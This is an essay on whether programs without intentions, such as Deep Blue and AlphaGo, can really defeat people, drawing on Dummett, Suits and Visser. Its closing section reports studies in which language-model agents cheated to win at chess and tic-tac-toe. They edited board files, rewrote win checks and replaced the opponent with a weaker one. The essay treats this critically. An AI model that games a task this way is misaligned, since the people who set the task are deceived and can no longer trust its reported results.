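# Can a machine without intentions defeat a person at chess or Go?

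## The question and the two matches behind it

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his time, by four games to one. Most people who mention these matches say that the machine defeated the man. Philosophers and some of the players have doubts about that description, because defeating someone sounds like something done on purpose, and it is hard to see what purpose either program had towards its opponent.

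### The matches

The 1997 match was a rematch. Kasparov had played an earlier Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996, where he lost the first game, then won three and drew two. IBM's team kept working on the machine and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to test it full time. The two sides played again in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. He lost the sixth in 19 moves, after what they think was a mistake in the order of two opening moves. IBM's own history of the project, *Deep Blue*, describes the machine as the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Deep Blue was a parallel computer that evaluated about 200 million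 chess positions a second and used the scores to choose its moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The match in Seoul ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running report by the head of DeepMind, records that AlphaGo won the first three games, which settled the match. Lee won the fourth after a move that commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo won the fifth when Lee resigned after 280 moves. DeepMind had promised to give the million-dollar prize to charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaGo as a system that learned plausible moves from the games of human experts, improved by playing against itself, and then looked for the move most likely to lead to a win.

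The companies' own accounts are inconsistent about who won. IBM's history credits the computer system with defeating Kasparov, then in the next sentence calls the result "Big Blue's victory", using a nickname for the company. Hassabis, writing ten years after Seoul, calls AlphaGo the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, but later in the same piece recalls "the moment we won the match". The term "machine" is also ambiguous. The Utrecht philosopher Visser points out in *Meeting on Neutral Ground* (2020) that people who say "machine" here usually mean a program. The program needs a powerful computer, but no particular one. Visser suggests that the human's opponent may be best described as a program plus computing power, which he places somewhere between an abstract object and a concrete one.

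Most of the attention in 1997 went to a different question, whether Deep Blue was intelligent, which is easy to confuse with whether it could defeat a person. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noticed how many people were rushing to assure everyone that it was not actually intelligent (McDermott (1997), *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*; a shortened version ran in the *New York Times* that May). *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, sorts the commentators into alarmists, who saw the vanguard of an army of superhuman intellects, and deflationists, who saw an overgrown cash register. Kasparov ended up close to the deflationists. In *The chess master and the computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. But he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock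 did not make him feel any better, so he still considered it a loss. Deciding whether the machine was intelligent therefore doesn't settle whether it could defeat a person, since an unintelligent machine might do so and an intelligent one might produce winning moves without being anybody's opponent.

### The sceptical argument

The doubt about defeat can be put in four steps:

1. To defeat someone is to compete with them and win.
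2. Competing with someone requires intending to win against them.
3. A program that optimises a fixed objective intends nothing.
4. So no program has defeated a person.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, at least for the kind of program in step 3. Whether those three are true depends largely on the meaning of some words that people ordinarily use loosely.

An *objective* is a quantity to make as large as possible, such as the number of boxes a family can fit in a moving van. A *fixed objective* in a game program is one that is set before play starts and that the program's moves serve to increase.

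An *optimiser* is a system that selects among options by how well they score on an objective. For example, a car's route planner compares possible routes by driving time and displays the fastest, though nobody thinks it wants to reach the destination.

An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides what an agent does. Someone who intends to catch the six o'clock train sets an alarm, packs the night before and goes to bed early. The intention coordinates these actions, and it would have led to different ones if the train left at noon.

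*Intentionality* is a broader term than *intention* and means the property of being about something. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs, although the list intends nothing. This aboutness is *derived*, which means that the list has it only because people use or interpret the marks in a certain way. Visser says the same of a pocket calculator. It doesn't understand numbers or intend to follow the rules of addition, yet people say that it calculates, and that it has malfunctioned when the sum is wrong, because they designed it for calculating and use it for that.

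The difference matters for step 3. A number in Deep Blue's memory could be about a bishop, at least in the derived way, without Deep Blue intending anything. Showing that a program's states are about chess therefore does not show that the program intends to win.

### Where people get off

Every one of the four steps has its deniers.

The usual reply to the claim that defeat requires competing (step 1) is that the rules of chess and Go assign a win, a loss or a draw to the way a game ends, whoever or whatever produced the moves. On this view, "Deep Blue defeated Kasparov" reports only the *result by the rules*. Visser grants that the criterion of winning is neutral between humans and machines, so neutral that a machine can check whether a side has met it. But he thinks the idea of winning is bound up with self-awareness and with having interests of one's own.

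Step 2, that competing requires an intention to win, is appealing because of comparisons with other machines. AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017, and a report on the match in the magazine The World of Chinese mentions people who likened playing the program to racing a car or lifting weights against a crane. A crane that lifts more than a weightlifter has not obviously defeated anyone. The reply is that a crane lifts the same load whatever the weightlifter does, while a game program responds to the other side's moves. If its responses lower the other side's chances, it is in *opposition* to that side, and on this view competing requires only opposition. Visser offers a different reply, which is about playing rather than competing. He holds that a program and a human master play a game together because people have set the program up within a practice they share,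 and that the program doesn't need intentions of its own.

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote about the 1997 match in *Time* before its last game. He firmly accepted step 3 of the argument. Deep Blue, he wrote, wants nothing, fears nothing and cares about nothing, and it plays chess for the same reason that a toaster toasts. Yet he still wrote that it could win: "It can win at chess, but not because it wants to." If that sentence makes sense, and it seems to, then winning does not require wanting to win. A defender of the argument has to say that "win" there means only the result by the rules, and that defeating a person is something more.

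Players have tended to side with Gelernter about what goes on inside the programs. Ke Jie called AlphaGo a cold machine, and Lee says in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* that human moves carry a player's personality and emotions and an AI's do not. This gives step 3 less support than it seems to, because people can also act coldly and on purpose. The opposite view of step 3 draws mainly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. People who play against chess programs do this all the time ("it wants my rook"), and their predictions are often good. According to this reply, a system that can be reliably predicted in this way has goals in the sense that matters, even though it also optimises a fixed objective.

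Some people reject the conclusion outright. They argue that the programs won the matches, so any argument to the contrary must have a false premise. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it does not identify the false premise. Others accept the conclusion and credit people with the wins. Kasparov called the 1997 result a human achievement by the members of the IBM team, and Schaeffer and Plaat similarly considered his loss a triumph for mankind.

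Kasparov also complained that people had intervened in the machine's play, a charge that Schaeffer and Plaat call unsubstantiated. In 1999 he was still shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" at an interviewer, as the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* recounts. His complaint can sound like the sceptical argument but is close to its reverse, because sceptics accept that the machine made every move and he disputed it. Had he been right, he would have been playing against someone who intended to beat him.

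The argument also has awkward consequences for the games that the humans won, though a sceptic can accept them. Lee is generally said to have beaten AlphaGo in the fourth game. If competing requires both sides to intend to win, he did not, because there was no competition to win, and the same goes for Kasparov's victory in 1996. If only one side needs to intend to win, Lee defeated AlphaGo once and AlphaGo never defeated Lee, even though Lee lost the match by four games to one.

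### Two ways to lack an opponent's intentions

The complaint that a machine plays "without an opponent's intentions" can mean that the machine lacks the intentions an opponent would have. Deep Blue did not intend to beat Kasparov, or to do anything else. The complaint can also mean that the machine has no representation of what its opponent intends, as Deep Blue had none of Kasparov's plans.

In people, intending to win and representing another player's intentions can occur separately. A child may badly want to beat her grandfather at draughts without ever wondering what he is planning. A coach watching from the side may read both players' plans correctly without intending to beat either of them.

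The four-step argument relies only on the claim that the machine has no intentions of its own. A program with a detailed model of Kasparov's plans could still intend nothing, so step 3 would still hold. But the lack of such a model probably explains some of the feeling that these contests were odd, because attention to the opponent was so one-sided. Kasparov prepared for a computer. In the first game of 1997, as Schaeffer and Plaat describe it, he gave up material for a better position because he believed that computers misjudge such trades. In the second, he aimed for a closed position, which Deep Blue had a reputation for handling badly.

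At an anniversary event in March 2026, Lee discussed his famous move in the game he won against AlphaGo. He said that he would never have played it against a human, and that he played it only to set off a bug in the program (김, 2026, *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어*, in the newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*). He therefore chose the move using a theory of how this particular opponent worked. The newspaper gives it as move 68, but DeepMind's report at the time gives it as move 78, followed by AlphaGo's mistake at move 79.

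Deep Blue evaluated positions on the board but could not assess Garry Kasparov's weaknesses as a player, though the people at IBM could. "Garry prepared to play against a computer," C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team said afterwards. "But we programmed it to play like a grandmaster." Both programs considered the replies open to their opponent, but that falls short of guessing what the opponent is thinking.

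### Conflict, game, optimisation

The dispute involves three descriptions of the same match. As a conflict, it is a struggle between two sides that want incompatible things and try to stop each other from getting them. As a game, it is an activity that exists only because of its rules, which the players accept so that they can play. As an optimisation, it is a search for the moves that score best on a fixed objective, with the other side's replies treated as part of the problem.

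## What makes a result a win

The rules of chess determine who won a game without referring to anyone's wishes. White has checkmated Black if it is Black's turn, a white piece attacks the black king, and Black has no legal move that ends the attack. A computer can test for this by first checking whether any white piece attacks the king. If one does, the computer tries each of Black's possible moves on a copy of the board and checks again. If the king is still under attack every time, the computer reports a win for White. This procedure works without any concept of winning or of why anyone would want to win, and it would work the same if its author had used a different label for the result.

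The rules assign results to whole games, not only to final positions. A checkmate doesn't count if the player reached it by an illegal move, and many games end earlier because someone resigns, as Lee did in the fifth game in Seoul. Lee presumably resigned because he expected to lose, but under the rules only the resignation matters, and a machine can record that too.

### Knowing the wins without knowing the aim

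In his article *Truth* (1959), the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett compared truth to winning a board game. Suppose someone describes a game by giving the starting position and the permitted moves, and then sorts the final positions into "win", "lose" and perhaps "draw". This description omits the fact that players try to win, though readers who already know the word "win" will assume it. Someone who knew the labels only from the description could sort every final position correctly without knowing that players aim at some and avoid others. Dummett thought this person would be missing part of the concept of winning. He thought a theory that merely sorts sentences into true and false has a similar gap, because it omits the fact that people aim to say true things.

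To show that the gap is real, he imagined a variant of chess in which each player tries to make the other give checkmate. The pieces move as usual and the same positions are checkmates, so the formal description is identical to that of chess. But it is plainly a different game, because the players are trying to do something different. Every theorem about chess is still true of the variant, such as the theorem that a king and queen can force mate against a lone king. Players of the variant would have little use for that theorem, though, and would want to know when one side can force the other to give mate.

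A person can play chess without trying to win. A father who secretly lets his daughter checkmate him is trying to be checkmated, as players of the variant do, yet they are still playing chess, and she wins. The aim of winning seems to belong to chess as people generally play it. Dummett's comparison therefore gives less support to the sceptical argument, because a program with no aims might still win at a game whose players normally have them.

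The same gap appears in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines a two-player game by four things: a set of items to choose from, a function that determines whose turn it is, and, for each player, a set of sequences that count as wins. A player wins if the sequence of choices is in that player's set. According to the entry, this definition omits what is probably the most important feature of games, that people play them and aim to win. The entry also raises a question, which it names after the biologist Richard Dawkins, about what a player achieves by winning. Without an answer, saying that a player is "trying to win" explains nothing.

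The logician Jaakko Hintikka tried to answer this for the games he used to define truth. He called one player Myself and the other Nature, a hostile opponent that can't be relied on to supply what Myself is looking for. The entry argues that this story is unconvincing, partly because Nature's motives make no difference to the game. A formal game still works if one of its players has no motives.

### Visser's argument

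Visser credits Dummett with an illuminating discussion of this contrast and uses it to ask whether a contest between people and machines could show that people are superior. If only a human being could count as winning, the contest would assume what it was meant to prove. Its criterion of success therefore has to be *neutral*, by which Visser means that one can understand it without relying on any theory of what human beings are. Checkmate is neutral in this sense, but in his view the idea of winning is not, because it involves self-awareness and having aims and interests of one's own.

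Visser's main example is AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that plays both chess and Go. He allows that AlphaZero knows the aim of the game "extensionally", meaning roughly that it picks out the right positions, but says it doesn't know that reaching one of them is winning and therefore desirable. In a comic dialogue, he has AlphaZero complain to a therapist that it can't master the concept of winning and sees no difference between playing itself and playing someone else. The therapist diagnoses the lack of a self and consoles AlphaZero that something without a self can't be depressed about it.

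Researchers sometimes make a criterion neutral on purpose. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber wanted to use games to test artificial intelligence. They considered the games scholar Jesper Juul's definition of a game, in which the player makes an effort to influence the outcome and feels attached to it, but thought that requiring such a player would beg the question about artificial intelligence. Their own definition requires only an agent that can affect the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the game's state. This is sensible for a test, but because they left out effort and attachment to keep the test fair, a program's success on it is not evidence that winning doesn't involve them.

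Visser nevertheless thinks that programs really play, and he argues for this using the examples of his pocket calculator and a cash machine. A person who adds 537, 858 and 97 and gets anything other than 1,492 has failed to do what she intended, whereas a calculator that displays 1,493 has only malfunctioned.

A cash machine asks a customer whether she wants to withdraw money. The question is for her, although the machine is not aware that anyone is there. Visser considers whether the programmers or the bank manager might be the ones asking, but finds this implausible because they don't know her. By the same reasoning, a program's makers would not automatically be the ones playing. Visser argues that people have arranged things so that the right question appears in the right circumstances. Customer and machine both belong to a system of *shared intentionality*, the purposes and meanings that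 people maintain together. A game between AlphaZero and a human master is a real game for the same reason, even though the two are in a sense doing very different things.

Visser doesn't really explain why a place in a human practice is enough for a machine to calculate, ask a question and play chess, but not enough for it to win. Yet he writes, without qualification, that programs are winning at chess and Go. The most natural way to make his view consistent is to say that programs win in the way that calculators calculate. They satisfy the criterion, and satisfying it counts as winning because of what people do and care about. A sceptic who quotes Visser on the idea of winning should probably also quote his statement that programs are winning.

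It also isn't clear that self-awareness, aims and interests all matter equally. Someone can win a raffle with a ticket that her aunt bought without telling her. She wasn't aiming to win, but she does have an interest in the prize. If she can win without an aim, then the thing a program most clearly lacks may be a stake in the result. A defender of Visser could reply that a raffle isn't a contest, and that winning a contest takes more. That may be right, but then the extra requirement comes from the idea of a contest rather than the idea of winning.

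Visser is cautious about whether these differences are permanent. He says he doesn't know whether a machine could be nervous, or could act in the full sense that a person does, and he doesn't understand what it would mean for a machine to have its own intentionality. He admits that a humanoid robot like those in science fiction films would quickly convince him. But he can also imagine a respected colleague slowly turning into an alligator, so he warns that imagining something doesn't make it possible.

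Visser concludes that contests are the wrong place to look for what distinguishes people from machines. Because the criterion has to be neutral, it excludes whatever can't be described neutrally, such as self-awareness. His example is the monster Grendel in *Beowulf*, who has the strength of a great warrior but lacks the acceptance of death that makes strength heroic. Visser expects that programs may eventually do better than people at every task with a clear and testable aim. He thinks this matters little for the value of humanity, as nobody saw a deep philosophical problem in machines being physically stronger. He considers Lee and Fan Hui, another professional who lost to the program, the heroes of the AlphaGo matches because they had to live through losing to a machine.

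This is a good reason not to treat the score in Seoul as a measure of human worth, but not much of a reason to deny that AlphaGo won. A weightlifting result still counts even though it, too, leaves out the lifter's courage.

### Winning at arithmetic

Computability logic, a theory of what machines can compute, gives the clearest example of how little a win can require. *A Survey of Computability Logic* (Japaridze, 2016) treats every computing task as a game between two players, Machine and Environment. The environment is whatever the machine has to deal with, such as a capricious user or the forces of nature. A game consists of a set of legal *runs* (sequences of moves) and a function, Wn, that assigns each legal run a winner. If a run is illegal, the player who made the first illegal move loses. A task is computable if some machine wins the game whatever the environment does.

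Japaridze gives the example of Bob, who is using a computer to prepare his US tax return. Bob's move is to enter a number m, which amounts to asking for 28% of m. The machine answers with a number n, and it wins if and only if n = 0.28m. If Bob enters 100,000, the machine wins by answering 28,000 and loses by answering 27,000. Bob doesn't want to beat it, because a wrong answer could get him into trouble with the tax authorities. If the machine loses, it is malfunctioning, like Visser's calculator.

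In Japaridze's theory, a machine can win without making a move. In the game of adding one to a number, the machine counts as the winner until the user types a number, because it has no question to answer. Once the user types 5, the machine is losing until it answers 6. Japaridze also treats statements as games with no moves, which the machine wins if the statement is true, as with "snow is white".

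The mathematics is sound, and Japaridze doesn't claim that the machine triumphs over anyone. But the tax example has two players, legal moves and a winner, and although Bob loses every time his software works, nobody would say that it has defeated him. Someone who thinks defeat is only a matter of losing under the rules could answer that Bob's exchange with the computer isn't a game that people play against each other, and that the claim was only about games like chess. That seems a fair restriction, so the next example is from chess.

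### One checkmate, produced in three ways

The shortest possible chess game ending in checkmate takes two moves by each side. White moves the f-pawn one square, Black moves the e-pawn two squares, White moves the g-pawn two squares, and Black's queen goes to h4, where it attacks the white king along a diagonal. The king has no safe square to move to, and White can neither block the attack nor take the queen.

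Suppose a beginner called Anna plays White in three games that all go exactly like this. In the first, Black is a person who sees the mate and plays it. In the second, Black is a program that scores the available moves and selects the same move because it ends in checkmate. In the third, a lottery picks each of Black's moves at random from the legal ones. Black had 30 legal moves on the last turn, so the lottery had a one in thirty chance of giving mate.

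Anna lost all three games, and the moves and final position were the same each time, so a machine that checks results could not distinguish the games. Nobody broke a rule in any of them. Following the rules is not enough to play well, as Bernard Suits points out about poker in *What Is a Game?*, because the rules permit good and bad plays equally.

The games differ in why the queen went to h4. If Anna had been playing Dummett's variant against the person, the person would have kept the queen away from h4, and so would a program whose makers had given it the variant's objective. The lottery would still have played the mate one time in thirty, because it uses only the legal moves, which are the same in both games. Whether it is playing chess or the variant depends entirely on what the people around it have in mind. Its good move was also an accident, whereas Visser says that the good play of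 real chess programs is not.

The person can also want to win, enjoy having won, or notice that Anna is a beginner and decide to spare her. If step 3 of the sceptical argument is true, the program can't do any of this, although it found the same move for what looks like the same reason.

The example mainly concerns step 1, the claim that defeating someone means competing with them and winning. People who reject this step because "defeated" refers only to the result under the rules have to accept that the lottery defeated Anna. They can accept this, since she did lose a game of chess. But most people would probably say that Anna lost but nothing defeated her, or that she defeated herself with two terrible pawn moves. If they are right, defeat requires more than a result, and step 1 is correct at least to that extent.

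This doesn't yet support the sceptic's step 2, the claim that competing requires an intention to win. Like the program, the lottery has no intention to win, but unlike the program, it chooses its moves without regard to which positions count as wins. If Anna's friends would say that the program defeated her and the lottery didn't, they may be looking for an opponent whose moves are selected because they lead to a win, whether or not anybody intends it.

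## Whether a program can play a game

Unlike the lottery, the program that checkmated Anna selected its last move because the move ended the game in its favour. That may be enough to make the program an opponent. But someone could object that it wasn't playing chess, any more than a thermostat plays a game against the cold. And if it wasn't playing, it seems odd to say that it won, except in the sense that the rules count checkmate as a win. Philosophers who discuss what playing a game involves often start from Bernard Suits's definition in *The Grasshopper* (1978).

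### Suits's definition

Suits was answering Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his main example of things that share no common feature and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, traces the book directly to this challenge. Suits's short answer was that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer answer, which Huang and Ryall (2017), in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, quote in full, has four elements:

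- The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs that players try to bring about, such as a golf ball in a hole. "Prelusory" means "before the game", and the goal has to make sense before anyone plays. Huang and Ryall give checkmate as the prelusory goal of chess and treat winning as a further goal.
- The *permitted means* are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules allow.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid efficient ways of reaching the goal and leave less efficient ones. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf.
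- The *lusory attitude* is the players' acceptance of the rules because the rules make the game possible.

A chess program uses permitted means, because its moves are legal. Whether it pursues the prelusory goal depends on how much "pursuing" involves. In a 1967 article that Yorke quotes, Suits wrote only of an activity "directed towards bringing about a specific state of affairs", but in the book he wrote of an attempt to achieve one. The older wording fits a program better, because a program's moves change with the position in ways that keep leading towards mate. They are therefore directed at mate in a fairly plain sense (researchers have proposed ways to measure this). An attempt sounds more like something an agent intends. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whom Huang and Ryall discuss, suggests that all games are intentional activities. If he is right and programs intend nothing, they don't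 play games.

A defender of programs could go back to Wittgenstein and argue that what Deep Blue did resembles ordinary chess closely enough to count. McGinn objects that family resemblance is too loose, so that almost anything will count as a game. He has a point, because Bob's exchange with his tax software also resembles a game in several ways.

The constitutive rules are harder to apply to a program, because they are supposed to forbid some more efficient way of reaching the goal. The rules forbade Kasparov to pocket Deep Blue's queen, which he could physically have done, but Deep Blue had no such option for them to forbid.

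### Keeping a rule and accepting it

A typical chess program contains a routine that lists the legal moves in a position, and the program chooses from this list. Diagonal rook moves are never on the list, so the program doesn't consider them and then reject them.

A program's inability to make illegal moves doesn't by itself show that it fails to accept the rules. A woman playing on a chess website can't move a rook diagonally either, because the site puts the rook back on its square. But she accepts the rules, since she chose a site that enforces them and would follow them on a wooden board where nothing stopped her. So accepting a rule depends partly on what someone would do if nothing enforced it.

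Suppose a programmer changes the program's routine by mistake so that it also lists diagonal rook moves. The program will make these moves whenever they score best, because nothing else in it keeps rooks on straight lines. People would call this a bug rather than cheating. This seems to me a better reason to deny that a chess program accepts the rules than the fact that it can't break them.

The lusory attitude also requires a reason for accepting the rules. Huang and Ryall distinguish two readings of Suits's phrase "just because". It could mean that making the game possible must be the player's only reason, or that it must be a reason and the player needs no other. Suits preferred the second reading, which lets professionals who play for money count as players. Kasparov was therefore playing in 1997 despite the prize fund, and IBM's commercial motives wouldn't disqualify Deep Blue. Deep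 Blue, however, had no reasons at all. Only its programmers had a reason for accepting the rules, since a machine that ignored them would have been no use for playing chess.

Suits's short definition also says that play is voluntary. Yorke reports that Suits rejected Eric Berne's account of the "games" people play with each other out of neurotic need, because an activity that someone has to engage in is not gameplay. Deep Blue did not volunteer to play chess, but it was not compelled to play in the way Berne's people are. They are under a pressure that they might escape, whereas Deep Blue was under no pressure, even though it could do little except play chess.

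In chess, it is unusually easy to mistake following a rule for accepting it, because software can check every move before it counts. Miah (2008), in *A Deep Blue Grasshopper*, argues that chess is the wrong kind of game for testing humanlike intelligence, and prefers games closer to sport, which leave more room for creativity and spontaneity. Such games would also help show whether a machine accepts the rules it follows. A football-playing robot with arms could break the rule against handling the ball, so its behaviour would show whether anything in it weighed against doing so.

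### The trifler, the cheat and the prisoner

Suits describes two kinds of people who sit at the board without quite playing. A *trifler* follows the rules but doesn't pursue the goal, like someone who makes only legal moves while trying to arrange his pawns in a pretty pattern. A *cheat* does pursue the goal but breaks the rules, perhaps by moving a bishop to a better square while his opponent is away.

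Suppose the trifler and the cheat each give checkmate. The trifler has won by accident, but his opponent has still lost, and a tournament official would record the result. The cheat has no claim to have won. Suits held that the ends and means of a game are inseparable, as Huang and Ryall put it, so trapping the king is an achievement in chess only if the player did it by permitted means. Breaking the rules therefore weakens a claim to have won more than ignoring the goal does. A working chess program neither breaks the rules nor ignores the goal. The lottery that mated Anna is like the trifler, except that it lacked even his plan for the pawns.

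Someone can meet every part of Suits's definition except the lusory attitude. For example, a guard might make a prisoner play chess every evening. The prisoner keeps the rules because the guard hits him when he breaks them, and he tries to win because a win earns him extra bread. He doesn't care whether the rules make chess possible. By Suits's definition, he isn't playing a game, but if he checkmated the guard, most people would say that he beat him.

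If that is right, the lusory attitude helps to explain why an activity is play, but a person without it can still defeat someone. A program's lack of the attitude would then be a poor reason to deny that it defeated Kasparov. A sceptic can point out that the prisoner at least intended to win, but this objection returns to the claim that competing requires an intention to win. Suits's definition supports that claim only through the word "attempt".

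### If chess is not a game

Suits's definition is also hard to apply to chess between people. Vossen (2008), in *Chess is Not a Game*, uses Suits's own terms to argue that chess is not a game. She distinguishes a game from the idea of a game, and holds that a game of chess has a prelusory goal but the idea of chess does not. The contrast with golf makes this plausible, because a ball can be in a hole whether or not anyone has invented golf, but no arrangement of pieces is a trapped king without the rules of chess.

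*Illusory checkmates* reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a prelusory goal has to be identifiable in advance, and that nobody can know before chess is played that any checkmate position is achievable. Some positions only look like checkmates. For example, someone could set up a black king trapped by nine white pawns and a queen, but no legal game leads there because White starts with eight pawns and never gets another. On this view, people discover checkmates through chess, which makes chess more like mathematics or physics than like darts.

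One might reply that Anna's game shows that checkmate is possible after two moves by each side, and that a beginner could work this out before playing. A defender of the essay would presumably answer that working it out already uses the rules of chess, so it is one of the discoveries in question. Suits knew that chess was a difficult case. In his book, which is largely a dialogue, the character Skepticus raises an objection about chess that the podcast Very Bad Wizards discusses.

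If Vossen is right, neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov was playing a game in Suits's sense, so the definition gives no reason to treat them differently. People would also have been defeating one another at chess for centuries without playing a game, so defeating someone at chess wouldn't require playing a game. Many readers will instead conclude that the definition is too narrow, since chess is such a clear example of a game. That doesn't help the sceptic either, because a definition that wrongly excludes Kasparov may wrongly exclude Deep Blue too.

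### Tennis against a wall

Another argument that programs don't play comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. It holds that a person using a chess computer isn't playing chess, just as someone hitting a ball against a wall isn't playing tennis. A tennis player tries to anticipate an opponent who has plans and moods, and knows the opponent is doing the same. A wall has no plans, so hitting a ball against it is only practice. On this view, chess against a computer is likewise only a kind of testing or analysis, because the computer can't bluff and nobody expects it to surprise them.

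The last part is doubtful as a description of what happened. Kasparov complained in 1997 that people had intervened in the machine's play, which suggests that he did not regard it as he would a wall. The argument also requires a lot of feeling from a player. Schaul and colleagues mention the game designer Raph Koster's remark that none of the definitions of games he considered contain the word "fun", and Kasparov probably had little fun in his final game.

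Solitary games are a more serious problem. People play sudoku and patience alone, and defenders of the wall argument accept that such games exist. So at most, only games for two require a second mind. Kasparov could then have been playing a game after all, but a solitary one in which Deep Blue was equipment, like the cards in patience. This is quite a good position for a sceptic, because when someone loses at patience, nobody thinks the cards defeated her.

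Playing against Deep Blue differs from playing patience, because the order of the cards is fixed after the shuffle, whereas Deep Blue's moves depended on what Kasparov played. But responding to each move isn't enough to show that a program is playing, because a wall also responds to each shot, returning the ball at an angle that depends on how the player hit it. How hard the ball will be for the player to reach has no effect on the angle at which the wall returns it.

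Suppose an engineer mounts the wall on motors and adds a camera. Before each return, the wall turns so that the ball will land as far from the player as possible. She soon learns to disguise her shots and to hit them faster than the motors can turn. The wall still has no plans or moods, and she may still call this practice. But the wall now opposes her, and she has to treat it as something that makes her shots fail. Deep Blue resembled this wall much more than the ordinary one. If competing requires only opposition, the wall argument does not show that Deep Blue failed to compete, even if the argument is right about what was missing from the experience.

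Visser would go further and say that Kasparov and the program were playing together, because the program had a place in a practice that people share. The phenomenologist can agree that the practice exists and still insist that only one participant experienced it. They disagree about whether a player must experience the game to be playing it, and learning how the program chose its moves seems unlikely to settle that.

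### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine would invent a game when it was not assigned one. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read the position of everything as text and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. There was no score. Each session started with the message "Begin", and when the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

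Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours alone on their own copy of the island. Every hour, the researchers reset each island and cleared the agent's working context, leaving it only the notes and programs it had saved. The agents climbed, built towers, threw cubes at the ring as if it were a basketball hoop, and ran experiments on the island's physics. One of them laid out a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to find a shape it hadn't made yet.

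Cloos and colleagues report four signs of play: the agents made up rules and challenges, returned to activities in varied forms, engaged in make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake without being strongly attached to them. The first sign bears most directly on Suits, whom they cite. One agent built a monument, put eight cubes around it and set itself the task of circling it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Walking would have been easier, so this is close to a textbook case of an unnecessary obstacle. Unlike a chess program, the agent could have broken its rule at any moment.

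Another agent recorded fifty juggling cycles and later found that the timings were too short for real catches, because it had been grabbing each cube again before it could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. The simulator had allowed all of those catches and no one else was keeping score, but the agent gave up the record because it didn't fit what the agent had set out to do. A chess program whose list of legal moves wrongly included illegal ones would have gone on using them.

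It is less clear that the agent *accepted* a rule as a person does. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people setting themselves challenges and admitting that a record didn't count. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned things about an unfamiliar world that later helped them. When the researchers asked for as many five-block towers as possible in an hour, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. This is good evidence that the agents learned, but it doesn't show why the juggler cancelled its record. The researchers say that they haven't identified the mechanisms behind the behaviour, and they leave open whether the agents experienced any fun.

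The starting instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored, which could explain the range of activities. The researchers ran five more agents with a shorter prompt that left out this description, and saw no clear difference in that range. This partly answers the worry, although a wide range of activities is not the same as play. The choice of model mattered more. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the full instructions.

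The scoring is weaker evidence than the individual episodes because a language model read the records and identified the episodes of play. In a comparison of three Claude models, the judge was also a Claude model, Opus 5. The researchers took precautions, such as removing the models' names and telling the judge to count only actions in the simulated world, but a judge trained on similar text could still identify play too readily.

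The cube-hopper may have a better claim than Deep Blue to have been playing, but neither it nor the other agents had an opponent. This is the main limit on using them to answer whether a machine can defeat a person.

### Winning by changing the game

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, set language-model agents to beat a chess engine and gave them enough access to a computer to interfere with the game. It reported that the agents sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. This is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a task as stated by doing something its designers didn't intend.

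*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe and distinguishes several methods. Most often, the models edited the file that stored the board. They removed the opponent's pieces, gave themselves an extra turn, or set up a position one move from a win. The cheat did the same kind of thing with his bishop, and the models deserve the same verdict. A program that checked only the final board might report a win, even though the model had not reached that position by legal moves.

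Less commonly, models tried to edit the game's code so that its test for a win would favour them. This is even further from winning, because the game could then record a win without three marks in a row anywhere on the board.

Some models, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to weaken the opponent, for instance by replacing a component called "perfecttictactoe" with a worse algorithm. This case is harder to judge. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, so legal moves alone could not have beaten the original opponent. After the replacement, the agent could get three in a row using only legal moves. The rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover tampering with the other player, so the result may well be genuine under the rules. But the agent, like a boxer who drugs his rival's drink and then throws only legal punches, hasn't defeated the opponent it was set to beat.

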